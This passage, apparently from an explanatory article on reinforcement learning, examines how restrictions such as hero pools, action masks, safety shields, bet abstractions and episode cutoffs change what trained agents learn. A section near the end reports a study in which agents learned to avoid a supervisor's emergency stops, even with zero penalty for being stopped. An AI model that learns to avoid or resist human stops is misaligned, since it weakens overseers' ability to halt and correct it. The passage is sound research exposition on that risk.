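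The other method simplified the game at first and later removed the restriction. The researchers divided the 40 heroes into four groups of ten and trained a separate network on one fixed matchup within each group. They then trained a single network to imitate all four, and only after that let it play with random teams from the whole pool. This took 336 hours. The resulting system won 40 of 42 matches against professionals and 97.7% of 642,047 public matches against top-ranked players. Narrow early practice helped this system because the last stage of training included the variety it would later face.

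But those opponents also had to choose from the 40 heroes. Honor of Kings had 101 heroes in October 2020, and *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) gives the total as 113. Even a system that learned every hero available at a given time would soon meet new ones.

None of these experiments tested an agent with heroes missing from its training, so it is unknown how Five would have played as or against an unfamiliar hero. OpenAI tested the agents from its larger pools with a few familiar heroes, and its final agent played both professionals and the public under the 17-hero limit. Five's network received the identities of heroes and abilities as categories, each represented by a set of learned numbers. A hero that never appeared in training would have had no useful numbers, so some loss of skill seems likely. In a blog post about the OG match, Irpan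 also pointed out that strategies from a limited pool may not generalize to the full game.

The closest available test comes from a one-against-one version of Honor of Kings. In *Honor of Kings Arena*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play the hero Diaochan against a scripted Diaochan, and it won 90% of its games in that matchup. When they replaced the opponent with each of the other heroes in their 20-hero environment, the agent's win rate fell sharply, and against some heroes it never won, although its own controls had not changed. The win rate also fell sharply when the agent had to control other heroes, whose abilities gave the same buttons different effects. Training on five matchups instead of one improved the results.

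Five practiced with 17 heroes in millions of combinations, so it would probably have coped better than an agent that had met only one opponent. Some of the differences may also come from the scripted opponents, since the game's designers wrote separate rules for each hero. We also can't tell from the win rates alone whether the agent lost its skill or still played skillfully but followed a plan that only worked against Diaochan. *Hokoff* (2024), a later benchmark based on the same game, includes separate tests for new heroes and new opponents.

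### Thousands of games under the same rules

From April 18 to 21, 2019, OpenAI let anyone play against Five online in an event called OpenAI Five Arena. Berner and colleagues wanted to know whether creative or unusual play could consistently beat it. Five played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and lost 42, a win rate of 99.4%. Its 7,215 wins included 3,140 games that the humans abandoned. Without those games, Five won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%. Since many players quit because they were losing, the fairest figure probably lies between the two.

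Twenty-nine teams beat Five at least once, but one team accounted for ten of its 42 losses, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019). WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena* adds that OpenAI had switched off learning for the event, so a team that found a successful approach could use it again. In an interview that Irpan quotes, OG player N0tail had said after his own defeat that he expected his team to win very reliably if it could play 50 games against Five. He later said that Five had exploitable flaws in how it dealt with vision. Five had initially trained without wards, the main tool for controlling vision, but nobody has shown that this is connected to those flaws.

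In GamesBeat's *OpenAI's Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*, OpenAI's chief technology officer, Greg Brockman, said that nobody had found the easy exploits that work on hand-programmed bots. This made him more confident that future AI systems could be made robust. The Arena matches support the first claim well, but the second goes further than they justify, because the Arena kept the limited hero pool and the other restrictions. Players could try new tactics against Five, but they couldn't use any of the hundred heroes outside its final pool.

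Within those limits, Five's robustness came partly from varied training. In 2017, an early OpenAI agent for one-on-one games beat scripted bots but got confused against people. It began to beat them after the developers randomized properties such as health, speed and starting level during training. This technique, called domain randomization, varies the training environment so that an agent can't rely on any one version of it. For Five, OpenAI also randomized the heroes and the items they bought. In the Arena, Five faced roughly the kinds of variation its developers had anticipated.

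Five also coped with a change it had not trained for. In all its training games, copies of the same network controlled its teammates. The Arena's cooperative mode replaced some of them with humans, and Five could still play. This surprised its developers, who had assumed it would need dedicated training. The commentator Sheever recalled that an AI teammate had died trying to help her, as if it trusted her to know what she was doing when she did not. An agent that has only played with copies of itself might well rely too much on its teammates, but this is a single anecdote, and a human player could have made the same mistake.

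### Did the restrictions change Five's goal?

Skillful play toward something other than winning would be evidence that the agent's goal had changed. Constant attacking isn't such evidence, because attacking was a good way to win as long as healing items kept arriving. The final agent also didn't always attack. Berner and colleagues describe it as applying pressure when it had a significant advantage, and avoiding fights to gather resources when it was behind.

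Earlier versions were less flexible. They won quickly if they gained an early lead but could not recover if they fell behind. They may have had a habit of attacking, or they may not yet have learned any other way to play. The final agent kept some of this boldness and was more willing than human players to attack with a badly wounded hero. Berner and colleagues saw this as a finely tuned sense of which risks were worth taking, but it might also have been left over from the months with extra couriers. Comparing Five's style with that of an agent trained only with one courier would help to settle this. OpenAI later trained such an agent, but the main comparison it reported was of playing strength.

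The agents' avoidance of Roshan is a clearer example of a habit, because it continued after the reason for it had gone. They gave up a large reward by staying away, and there is no sign that staying away was a goal in itself. Grouping in one lane looks more like a poor way of earning the intended reward than a skillful way of pursuing a different goal.

The best evidence that Five was not aiming purely at winning comes from a discovery made during debugging. A member of the team found that setting 128 of the network's learned parameters to zero made it win about 55% of games against the unaltered version. The total reward it earned, including the smaller rewards for gold, kills and buildings, stayed about the same. Berner and colleagues believe training missed this improvement because it barely affected the reward. The gap between reward and winning came from the scoring rule, not the restrictions,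 and could have arisen just as easily in the full game.

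## What happens when actions are removed during training?

Several of OpenAI's restrictions on Dota 2 limited what the agents could do. Developers limit actions in at least four ways. They can mask an action, so that the network has an output for it but a filter blocks it at certain steps, such as when a game agent would walk into a wall. They can script it, so that hand-written code decides when it happens. They can merge many actions into a few coarse ones, or leave an action out altogether. *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives examples of the last two. CartPole, a standard exercise in balancing a pole on a moving cart, replaces a continuous range of forces with a few fixed pushes, and one Minecraft training environment has no "sneak" command because its designers didn't consider it useful.

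How an action was removed affects what happens when developers lift the restriction. A masked action already has an output, which keeps whatever score training left there. A scripted or absent action needs a new output, whose first values are arbitrary. An agent with merged actions may never get finer-grained ones, but it can still meet opponents who use them.

### What a mask does to an action's score

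Many policy networks give every action a score $z$ and turn the scores into probabilities with a formula called the softmax:

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A mask replaces the score of a blocked action with a huge negative number, which makes its probability practically zero. Suppose three actions have scores of 2, 1 and 3, and a mask blocks the third. Since $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and $e^1 \approx 2.72$, the first two actions have probabilities of $7.39/10.11 \approx 0.73$ and $2.72/10.11 \approx 0.27$. When the developers remove the mask, $e^3 \approx 20.09$ is added to the sum, and the three probabilities become about 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. The agent now takes the previously blocked action about two times in three, although its network hasn't changed.

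Training could not have corrected that score through the action's own output while the mask was on. After the agent takes action $j$ and earns a total reward $G$, a basic policy gradient algorithm pushes each score $z_i$ by an amount proportional to

$$G\,(\mathbb{1}[i=j] - \pi_i)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[i=j]$ is 1 for the action the agent took and 0 for the rest. If the agent takes the first action and earns 1, the pushes without a mask are +0.76, −0.09 and −0.67, so the third score falls quickly. With the mask they are +0.27, −0.27 and 0. Huang and Ontañón derived this zero and proved that the masked update is still a correct policy gradient for the masked policy. The method works as intended, but it provides no information about the blocked action. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026), which applies masks to the scheduling of factory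 work, notes an odd consequence: training punishes a valid action that turns out badly more than an invalid one.

In a typical network, a blocked action's score is $z_a(s) = \phi(s) \cdot w_a$, where $\phi(s)$ is an internal summary of the state that all actions share, and $w_a$ is a set of weights for that action alone. If the mask blocks the action everywhere, $w_a$ starts at random and training on the reward never adjusts it. The score can still drift, because the shared summary changes as the agent learns about other actions, but this drift doesn't reflect whether the blocked action is a good idea. If the mask blocks the action only in some states, the agent learns $w_a$ in the others and may also give the action a high score in states where it is useless.

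Even a moderate score for a masked action can cause trouble. Suppose three actions start with scores of 0, and training raises the good action to 2 and lowers the bad one to −2, while the masked action stays at 0. Once the mask is removed, the agent takes the masked action about 12% of the time, seven times as often as the bad one. Over 20 such decisions, the agent has a 92% chance of taking the masked action at least once.

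### Experiments that took the mask away

Huang and Ontañón tested the effect of removing invalid actions in a small strategy game where an agent earned reward by sending a worker to gather resources. At each step, the agent picked a square on the map to choose which unit to command, but usually only two squares held a unit it could use. On the largest map, a random pick had a 1 in 288 chance of being valid. When a mask limited the choice to valid units and targets, the agents earned a reward of 40 on every map.

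When the trained agents ran without the mask, their average return fell to 33.5 on a map of 4 by 4 squares, 25.9 on 10 by 10, 17.3 on 16 by 16 and 17.4 on 24 by 24. On the 16-by-16 map, they picked an invalid unit about 165 times in games of at most 200 steps. This was a capability failure, since the agents wasted turns but showed no sign of pursuing a different goal. Agents that had trained without a mask and been penalized for invalid choices did even worse on the three larger maps, where none had an average return above 1.

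*Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Zabounidis, Siegelmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a more severe collapse in Craftax, a survival game with 43 actions, many of which are possible only in particular places. The strongest type of network, when trained with the mask, scored 45.6 with the true mask and −0.9 without it. The same type of network trained without any mask scored 43.9. In a simpler game about opening doors along a corridor, the masked agent's score fell from 1.0 to 0.3.

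The researchers trace the collapse to the shared summary. After masked training, the network's internal activity in states where an action was possible had a correlation of about 0.8 or higher with its activity in states where the action was not possible. Training had never required the network to tell these states apart because the mask did so at every step. The network had also learned to choose "descend" with a probability of at least about 0.5 on staircases. If its internal activity is similar on a staircase and on a bare floor, it will probably choose "descend" on both.

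Training without a mask also caused a problem. Descending is useless on most squares, so training lowered its score there, and because the network's parameters are shared, the score also fell on staircases the agent had not yet reached. The probability of descending a staircase fell from 1 in 43 to less than 1 in 10,000 within 50 million frames of play and stayed below 1 in 100 for more than 100 million frames. Zabounidis and colleagues prove that this suppression can be exponential under certain conditions. Their remedy keeps the mask during training but also trains the network to predict which actions are possible. The agent scored 43.2 using its own predictions in place of the mask, but only when the training concentrated on mistakes that would change the agent's choices. A more standard way of training the predictor gave 21.2.

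### Scripts and filters in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five always played with action filters of this kind. Berner and colleagues wrote simple checks for many actions, such as whether a spell had recharged or a valid target was nearby. Buyback, which returns a dead hero to the game, was available only to dead heroes. In the two games against OG, Five had an average of 8.1 main actions available at each step, out of a maximum of 30. The filters did not rule out every invalid target. Choosing an invalid target did nothing, so Five had to learn from experience which of the remaining targets were invalid.

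The scripts that bought Five's items and steered its courier also chose the order in which each hero improved its abilities and kept roughly the most valuable items in the six slots where a hero could use them. In matches, each hero followed a fixed order of abilities and a fixed list of lasting items, but OpenAI varied both somewhat during training. The scripts also replaced healing potions and other consumable items as the hero used them, until a certain time in the game.

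To Five, these scripts were part of the transition rule, so items arrived without it choosing them. Its victories therefore show that it could fight well with the equipment it received, but not whether it could have chosen that equipment itself. Berner and colleagues believe it could eventually have played better without the scripts, but they saw no reason to remove them once it had reached superhuman performance.

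The team had also learned that moving an action from the scripts to the network was risky. Each move raised the skill level that Five could potentially reach, but some made training unstable. An agent might quickly learn never to use a new action, and so not discover the few situations where it helped. It could then fail to learn, or even unlearn, other parts of the game that depended on using the action well.

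A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose a new action gains 1 in the 2% of situations where it is useful and loses 0.1 everywhere else. An agent that tries it at random averages 0.02 − 0.098, or −0.078, per use. Until the agent can recognize the useful situations, training lowers the action's score in every situation, and, as with Roshan, an agent that avoids the action learns nothing new about it. Zabounidis and colleagues measured much the same process with staircases. Berner and colleagues mention the problem only in passing and don't name the actions or say how often it occurred.

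OpenAI also gave teleporting its own output, much as it had separated wards from movement. It did this because heroes teleport rarely, and the team expected more common abilities to overwhelm the learning signal for teleporting.

### Fewer bets and merged hands in poker

Poker provides cleaner evidence about missing actions because researchers can calculate an optimal strategy for a simplified game instead of training an agent toward one. If that strategy has weaknesses in the full game, unfinished training can't be the cause.

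Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em has more than $10^{160}$ decision points, partly because players can bet any number of their chips. To make it manageable, researchers build a smaller game, called an abstraction, that treats similar hands as the same and allows only a few bet sizes, such as the amount in the pot or all of a player's chips ("all-in"). They then find an equilibrium of this smaller game, which is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. During play, the program converts its opponent's bet to a similar one in the abstraction and looks up its response. The strategy's exploitability is how much more the best possible opponent could win against it than against an equilibrium strategy for the full game.

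In *Abstraction Pathologies in Extensive Games*, Waugh, Schnizlein and colleagues (2009) tested the intuitive assumption that a more detailed abstraction produces a less exploitable strategy. They used Leduc hold'em, a poker game with six cards (two kings, two queens and two jacks). Each player gets one private card, and a shared card appears between two rounds of betting. The game is small enough to calculate exploitability exactly.

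| What both players could do in the simplified game | Exploitability in the full game (thousandths of a bet per hand) |
|---|---|
| **Fixed bet sizes, merged cards** | |
| Distinguish a king from the other private cards | 272.2 |
| Distinguish all three private cards | 359.9 |
| **Free bet sizes, fewer bets** | |
| Bet all-in only | 238.0 |
| Bet the pot or all-in | 373.3 |
| Bet half the pot, the pot, twice the pot or all-in | 94.0 |

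Letting both players distinguish queens from jacks made the resulting strategy more exploitable, and so did adding a pot-sized bet. A game can have several equilibria, so the solver might have found a poor one. Waugh and colleagues therefore calculated the least exploitable equilibrium for the more detailed card game. Its exploitability was 357.7, still worse than that of the equilibrium they had found with fewer distinctions. However, more detail often helped, and the abstraction with four bet sizes was by far the least exploitable of the three in the table.

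The effect also appears in a smaller game in which one player chooses A or B while the other chooses a, b, c or d. Against those four replies, A gives the first player payoffs of 7, 2, 8 and 0, and B gives 7, 10, 5 and 6. If the simplified game allows only B and c, the first player has to choose B, which guarantees at least 5 in the full game. If A is then restored but d is still missing, the solution changes to A, because A gives 8 against c. In the full game, however, the opponent can reply to A with d, which leaves the first player with 0. Restoring one action has therefore reduced the first player's guaranteed payoff from 5 to 0.

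Waugh and colleagues prove that if the opponent in the simplified game has every option, adding detail to a player's own side never makes the solution more exploitable. In their poker game, exploitability against such an opponent fell from 5.7 with only all-in bets to 2.8 with pot-sized bets as well, and to 0.4 with all four bet sizes. But solving a large game with an unrestricted opponent usually takes too much computation. Developers who restore an agent's actions while its training opponents remain restricted could make the agent more exploitable, though learning agents do not necessarily reach an equilibrium.

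Poker programs built from abstractions were also highly exploitable in the full game. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) describes an opponent with access to a program's strategy. After each action, the opponent updates the probability of every hand the program could hold, then makes the bet with the highest expected gain, assuming no further betting. It won several big blinds per hand from programs that had done well in an annual competition, whereas folding every hand would have lost them only 0.75 big blinds per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

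In the 2016 competition, by contrast, the top three programs finished within 0.024 big blinds per hand of one another. They all used the same basic approach, so their matches against one another were a poor test of the weaknesses they shared. Lisý and Bowling attributed considerably more of the exploitability to merged hands than to missing bets.

Later programs, including DeepStack and Libratus, addressed the problem by solving parts of the game again during play. When an opponent makes an unfamiliar bet, such a program can calculate a new strategy for the rest of the hand with the actual bet included, instead of rounding it to a familiar size. This restores a missing action once an opponent uses it, although the program still considers only some of the possible bets. The examples from Waugh and colleagues concern strategies calculated once from a fixed abstraction, so the later programs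 don't refute them.

### Harmful actions that were never available

Developers often block an action because it is dangerous. Suppose a training environment stops every attempt to delete a file. The files then stay in place whether or not the agent would delete them if it could. If blocked attempts carry no penalty, both kinds of agent can also earn the same reward. As with the coin that was always on the right of the fork, training does not favor the intended behavior, and an agent's clean record does not show that it would leave the files alone if it were able to delete them.

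*Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) compared agents trained with and without a "shield" that blocked risky moves. The agents played a two-player version of Snake, in which each player steers a growing snake and must avoid collisions. The shield calculated how likely each available move was to lead to a collision soon and blocked the risky ones. Some agents also received a penalty of 100 for every blocked move, so that they could learn what the shield was preventing. The reward encouraged risky play, since an agent could win by cutting off its opponent. After training, each agent played 1,000 games without the shield and 1,000 with a strict one.

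| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
| Strict shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, penalty for blocked moves | 776 | 919 |
| Looser shield, penalty for blocked moves | 741 | 925 |

All four agents performed about equally well while the shield prevented collisions. Without it, the agent that had trained unprotected won most often, and the one that had trained behind a shield with no penalties won least often. Penalties helped, but not as much as the experience of crashing. Könighofer and colleagues suggest this is because the penalties were given for moves that might lead to a crash later, which made the connection harder to learn. They conclude that an agent trained with a shield also needs one when deployed.

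*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) acknowledges that an agent may become dependent on its safety filter, but doesn't treat this as a problem if the filter stays on. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that training with a filter doesn't lower the performance an agent can eventually reach, provided the same filter remains in use. This is a good answer to the worry that safety filters hold agents back. But the safety comes from the filter, so it covers only the dangers the designers specified and lasts only while the filter works.

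A filter can also influence behavior it was not designed to control. In the driving simulations of *ShieldNN* (2020), a filter kept cars away from obstacles, but cars that trained with it hit the curb more often, both in training and in later tests. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that what an agent learns from having its actions overridden also depends on the algorithm. Some algorithms learn as if the override did not exist, while others learn to avoid it.

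If a simulator includes a harmful action, developers can see whether the agent takes it, but the agent may not learn restraint. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person block disastrous moves in Atari games for four hours, then trained a program to imitate the person's decisions. In simple cases, this prevented every disaster. A comparison agent without the blocking failed because of catastrophic forgetting, in which later training overwrites what a network has already learned.

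*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a tool that applies a shield as an action mask at every training step. It reports similar failures in unshielded agents. In a grid world where an agent could slip into lava, the unshielded agent reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the safety rule throughout training. In another, where an adversary chased the agent, the unshielded agent never learned to avoid it effectively.

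## What does cutting episodes short teach an agent?

Developers usually stop each training episode after a fixed number of steps and start another from a fresh position, because an agent that keeps starting over meets more varied situations than one that spends hours in the same place. The cutoff can change what the agent learns even though the reward code stays the same. The learning algorithm may treat the cutoff as a real ending, and the agent may never reach situations that only arise later.

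### A target of 1 or a target of 100

Many algorithms learn values by moving each estimate toward a target after every step. Suppose an agent earns a reward r and arrives in a new state s′. If the episode terminated there, no further reward can follow, and the target is

$$y = r$$

If a time limit truncated the episode, the agent could have gone on earning, so the target should include the discounted value of the new state, just as it does in the middle of an episode:

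$$y = r + \gamma V(s')$$

Researchers call this use of one estimate to improve another "bootstrapping".

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, and it never falls. With γ = 0.99, continuing forever is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The correct target at the time limit is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. An algorithm that treats the time limit as the end of the task uses a target of 1 instead, even though the robot has not fallen.

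The mistake also affects earlier steps. If the robot looks the same throughout the episode and can't see a clock, the algorithm can't tell the last step from any other, so its estimate settles on an average. In episodes of 300 steps, the effect is the same as a 1 in 300 chance of dying at every step:

$$V = 1 + 0.99 \times \tfrac{299}{300} \times V$$

This gives a value of about 75 instead of 100. Shorter episodes make the agent's future appear to be worth even less, and with 50-step episodes the value falls to about 34.

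The mistake was easy to make in Gym, the software library that preceded Gymnasium. Gym applied time limits by default and, as Towers and colleagues note, did not clearly separate termination from truncation.

### Two kinds of time limit

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2018) argues that how to treat a time limit depends on why it exists. If the limit is part of the task, as in a timed race, the algorithm should treat it as a real ending, and the agent should be able to observe how much time is left. If the limit is only a convenience for training, the algorithm should bootstrap at the cutoff, which means including an estimate of the rewards that would have followed.

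"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" compares three agents on a small grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move lost 1 point, standing still lost nothing, and episodes lasted three steps. An agent that could see the remaining time went to the nearest goal if it could get there and otherwise stayed where it was. An agent that bootstrapped at the cutoff, meaning it counted the reward it expected to earn if the episode continued, always headed for the 50, which is the best policy without a limit. The standard agent treated the limit as an ending but couldn't see the remaining time. It always headed for the nearest goal, even when it was too far away to reach, so its behavior wasn't optimal with or without the limit.

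A time limit can also make risks worthwhile. In another test, a car stuck in a slow queue has to reach an exit nine places ahead. Waiting is safe and moves it forward half the time. Overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time, which ends the episode. With only nine steps left, a car that always overtakes reaches the exit 13% of the time, compared with 0.2% for one that always waits. With unlimited time, a car that always waits is sure to arrive eventually, while one that always overtakes arrives only about 35% of the time, assuming it stays in place when it neither advances nor crashes.

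Agents that could see the clock learned when to risk overtaking. Those that couldn't see it learned a fixed mixture of waiting and overtaking for each position, and the mixture differed between training runs. If developers removed the time limit, any overtaking in that mixture would be a needless risk.

Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward, provides the clearest example of behavior that suits only a short episode. An agent that was given the remaining time learned to throw itself forward just before the limit, which Pardo and colleagues call a "photo finish". This gained some distance, but the robot would have fallen over if the simulation had continued. When the researchers instead bootstrapped at the cutoff, an agent trained in episodes of a few hundred steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

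They got a similar result with a simulated ball that had to push a cube to a series of targets. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent that bootstrapped at the cutoff reached far more targets than the standard one. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) later confirmed the benefit with a different learning algorithm. It was especially large for two simulated bodies that often reached the time limit.

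Most of these experiments measured agents' performance, so they don't show that mistaking a time limit for a real ending usually gives an agent a new goal. Pardo and colleagues acknowledge that standard agents often do reasonably well. The mistake matters less when episodes rarely reach the limit, when the agent can tell the time from what it observes, or when heavy discounting makes the distant future unimportant.

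Bootstrapping isn't always the better choice. Towers and colleagues give the example of a car that must complete a set number of laps as fast as possible. If the finish line is a true ending, it doesn't matter whether the car would crash just after crossing it. If the algorithm treats the finish as a truncation, the car learns to drive as though the race will continue, which is safer but slower.

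### Why an agent might prefer to crash

Endings can influence an agent's preferences even when the algorithm handles them correctly. Everything after a termination counts as zero, so an ending is attractive only if continuing is worth less than zero.

Suppose an agent loses 0.1 reward per step, perhaps to encourage it to work quickly. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, continuing forever is worth −0.1/(1 − 0.99) = −10. If crashing carries a penalty of 5 and ends the episode, the agent does better by crashing immediately. The designer may have meant the crash penalty to be severe, but it is only half the discounted penalty for continuing.

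A skilled agent might have no reason to crash. If it can finish the task in 100 steps and earn 10 on the last one, its total is about −2.6, which is better than the −5 for crashing. But an untrained agent doesn't know how to finish, so its total for continuing is close to −10. It may therefore learn to crash and never discover that it could finish. OpenAI Five's agents learned to avoid Roshan in much the same way.

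In a task that never ends, adding the same amount to the reward at every time step makes no difference, because every course of action gains equally. If some actions can end the episode, the same change favors longer or shorter episodes, depending on its sign. Reda and colleagues tested this with a simulated two-legged walker that earned a bonus for every time step it stayed upright. With the default bonus of 1, it learned to walk. With no bonus, it got stuck falling forward, and with a bonus of 5, it balanced in place without taking a step.

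### Imitators that go in circles

The same bias can appear when an agent learns to imitate an expert without any reward from the task itself. In adversarial imitation learning, a second network called a discriminator learns to distinguish the agent's actions from the expert's. It gives each action a score D between 0 and 1, which is higher the more the action looks like the expert's. The agent earns reward for actions that score well.

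Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that the usual reward formulas favor either staying in an episode or leaving it, regardless of what the expert did. One formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so extra steps can only add to the agent's total. Another, log D, is never positive, so the agent can avoid further losses by ending the episode. In both cases, the algorithm implicitly assigns zero reward to everything after the episode ends.

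In the example, the expert goes from the start to the middle and then to the goal. A second policy goes to the middle, returns to the start, and goes to the middle again before going to the goal. With the first formula, the step from start to middle earns about 0.30 and the step from middle to goal about 0.48, while the step back earns nothing because the expert never took it. With γ = 0.99, the expert's route earns about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06. The agent therefore gets more reward for taking the detour than for copying the expert.

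A third formula can produce both positive and negative rewards, but most are negative early in training because the discriminator easily distinguishes an untrained agent from the expert. As a result, agents commonly learn to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert.

Kostrikov and colleagues also observe that a built-in preference for long or short episodes can produce good results without any expert data. In a task where the expert mainly has to stay upright, an agent rewarded for every step will learn to stay upright too, so its success is weak evidence of how well it has learned to imitate.

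Their remedy is to represent the end of an episode as a state the agent never leaves, and let the discriminator learn a reward for that state. If the expert's episodes end at the goal, the agent can then earn reward for having finished as well. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) explains that this removes the bias in both directions, but that developers have to add the extra state to each environment.

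### Learning to avoid being stopped

An episode also ends when a human supervisor presses an emergency stop. In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) studied how a robot could learn from such stops. They began with a partly competent policy and trained it further with a penalty of 1 for each stop and no other information about the task. The supervisor was a simulated expert that usually intervened when the agent's action was much worse than the best one available.

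An agent can learn to avoid being stopped without learning to do the task. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, one version of the supervisor intervened only if the craft descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground altogether. The researchers' method also keeps the agent close to its original policy, which already contained some information about landing, and this agent landed successfully. With the usual supervisor, their method succeeded in 99% of landings, compared with 62% for the agent that only avoided stops. When the supervisor reacted 32 steps late, the success rates were 99% and 1%.

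The researchers then removed the penalty, so the reward for being stopped was zero. Training should have left the original policy unchanged. But when the algorithm treated each stop as a termination, the agent still learned to avoid being stopped, and its success rate at landing collapsed. Pronovost and colleagues explain that a policy can't collect more rewards after the episode ends, and that this loss outweighs everything else in the objective.

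"Zero reward" refers only to the reward for interventions. The agent's objective also included terms for staying close to the original policy and for varying its actions, which it could accumulate only while the episode lasted. The direction of the effect presumably depends on whether these terms are positive or negative overall. If they had been negative, the same mistake might have taught the agent to seek out stops, just as a penalty for each step can make crashing attractive.

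The remedy is to record the stop as a truncation. The supervisor still halts the agent, and the next episode still starts from the beginning, but the algorithm changes the target from −e to

$$y = -e + \gamma V(s')$$

where e is 1 if the supervisor intervened and 0 otherwise. Suppose that continuing from s′ is worth 10 and γ = 0.99. Without a stop, the target is 9.9. A stop with the penalty lowers it to 8.9 if the algorithm treats the stop as a truncation, but to −1 if it treats the stop as a termination. The intended penalty of 1 has then become a loss of 10.9.

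The experiment with zero reward used one simulated game, with no human supervisors or physical robots. The agent could not disable the stop or influence the supervisor; it could only fly differently. The experiment therefore shows that how training handles the end of an episode can create a preference against being stopped, but not that such an agent would resist shutdown by other means. Supervisors often want an agent to change its behavior to avoid a stop, but this agent did so in a way that interfered with landing, even though its developers had set no reward or penalty for being stopped.

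### Shields after the monsters have gone

Correct targets don't help much with situations the agent never reaches. Pronovost and colleagues found a sign of this when they made their simulated supervisor unreliable. When it missed 99% of the moments when it should have intervened, their method still succeeded in 95% of landings. When it had a 99% chance of interrupting a typical successful episode for no reason, success fell to 61%. They attribute the difference to unnecessary stops preventing the agent from seeing part of each episode.

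Shah and colleagues built a game to show how missing the later part of an episode can affect an agent's goal. The agent moves around a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. It gets a reward of 1 for collecting an apple and −1 if a monster catches it without a shield. If the agent has a shield, the collision destroys both the shield and the monster. Shields give no reward themselves, so the best policy is to concentrate on them while monsters remain and to collect apples once the monsters are gone.

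The researchers trained agents in episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them for 200 steps. Monsters were almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the goals "collect shields" and "collect shields while there are monsters" led to similar behavior in the shortest episodes. In the longer tests, agents often destroyed every monster. Agents trained in 25-step episodes then kept collecting shields and ended up with more shields and fewer apples than agents trained in 200-step episodes. Agents trained in 100-step episodes behaved almost identically to those trained in 200-step episodes. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields at about the same rate as an agent moving at random.

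The 25-step agents collected shields competently, so they had not lost their skill. They also still collected apples, and Shah and colleagues place their behavior in the middle of a range from always preferring shields to preferring them only when they are useful. The agents also had evidence that could have taught them the difference, since during training they had earned reward for apples but never for picking up a shield.

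The researchers later recalled that they knew in advance what effect they wanted and had to adjust the game quite a bit to get a fairly clean demonstration of it. In an early version, agents ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. In another, agents moved almost at random and never learned to plan good routes. For the final results, the researchers trained ten agents at each episode length, left out the best and the worst, and tested the other eight in 100 episodes each. Because the researchers tuned the game to produce the effect, it shows that short episodes can teach an agent to pursue something after it has stopped being useful, but not how often this happens by accident.

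Bootstrapping at the cutoff probably wouldn't have been enough. The target would then have included an estimate of what happens after step 25, but the agent would have had little experience to base it on. Pardo and colleagues warn that their method needs reliable predictions, and suggest varying the starting states when short episodes make it hard to explore everything. In the monster game, developers could keep the episodes short but start some with no monsters.

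Removing cutoffs doesn't guarantee that an agent will be ready for later situations. Shah and colleagues also trained an agent to chop down trees in a world that never reset. New trees appeared more slowly when fewer were left, so the best policy was to leave enough standing. At first the agent was bad at chopping, and getting faster always increased its reward. Once it was good at chopping, it cut down nearly every tree and then got almost no reward for a long period before it learned to hold back. When the researchers changed the game so that trees couldn't grow back once all were gone, the agent never recovered.

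### How far ahead OpenAI Five looked

Developers can also give future rewards less weight without cutting any episodes short, by lowering the discount factor, γ. For the upright robot, mistaking a 300-step limit for a real ending had the same effect as lowering γ from 0.99 to about 0.987.

Berner and colleagues tested this with OpenAI Five. They described how far ahead the agent looked by a time horizon,

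$$H = \frac{T}{1-\gamma}$$

where T is the game time between decisions, about 0.133 seconds. Their starting agent was already skilled and had trained with γ = 0.9993, which corresponds to a horizon of about 180 seconds. At that setting, a reward ten minutes away counts for less than 4% of its full amount. With a horizon of 12 minutes, it counts for about 43%.

The team continued training this agent with several longer horizons, and with the original one for comparison. Longer horizons increased the win rate against the starting agent, up to the longest the team tried (between 6 and 12 minutes), but the gains shrank as the horizon grew.

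Further training with a longer horizon improved the agent's play, so the short horizon had evidently held it back. But the researchers measured only how often the agents won, not whether they valued different things, such as early fights or saving resources for later. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a short horizon had taught the agent a different goal.

### Language models that run out of room

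For a language model, an episode is usually one response, which ends when the model produces a special maror reaches a maximum number of tokens (words or pieces of words). *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the reward typically comes only at the end and that developers commonly set the discount factor to 1. Nearly all current methods learn from the total reward of a complete response and do not bootstrap. They therefore don't estimate what the model might still have achieved after a cutoff, and an unfinished response receives whatever score the grader gives it.

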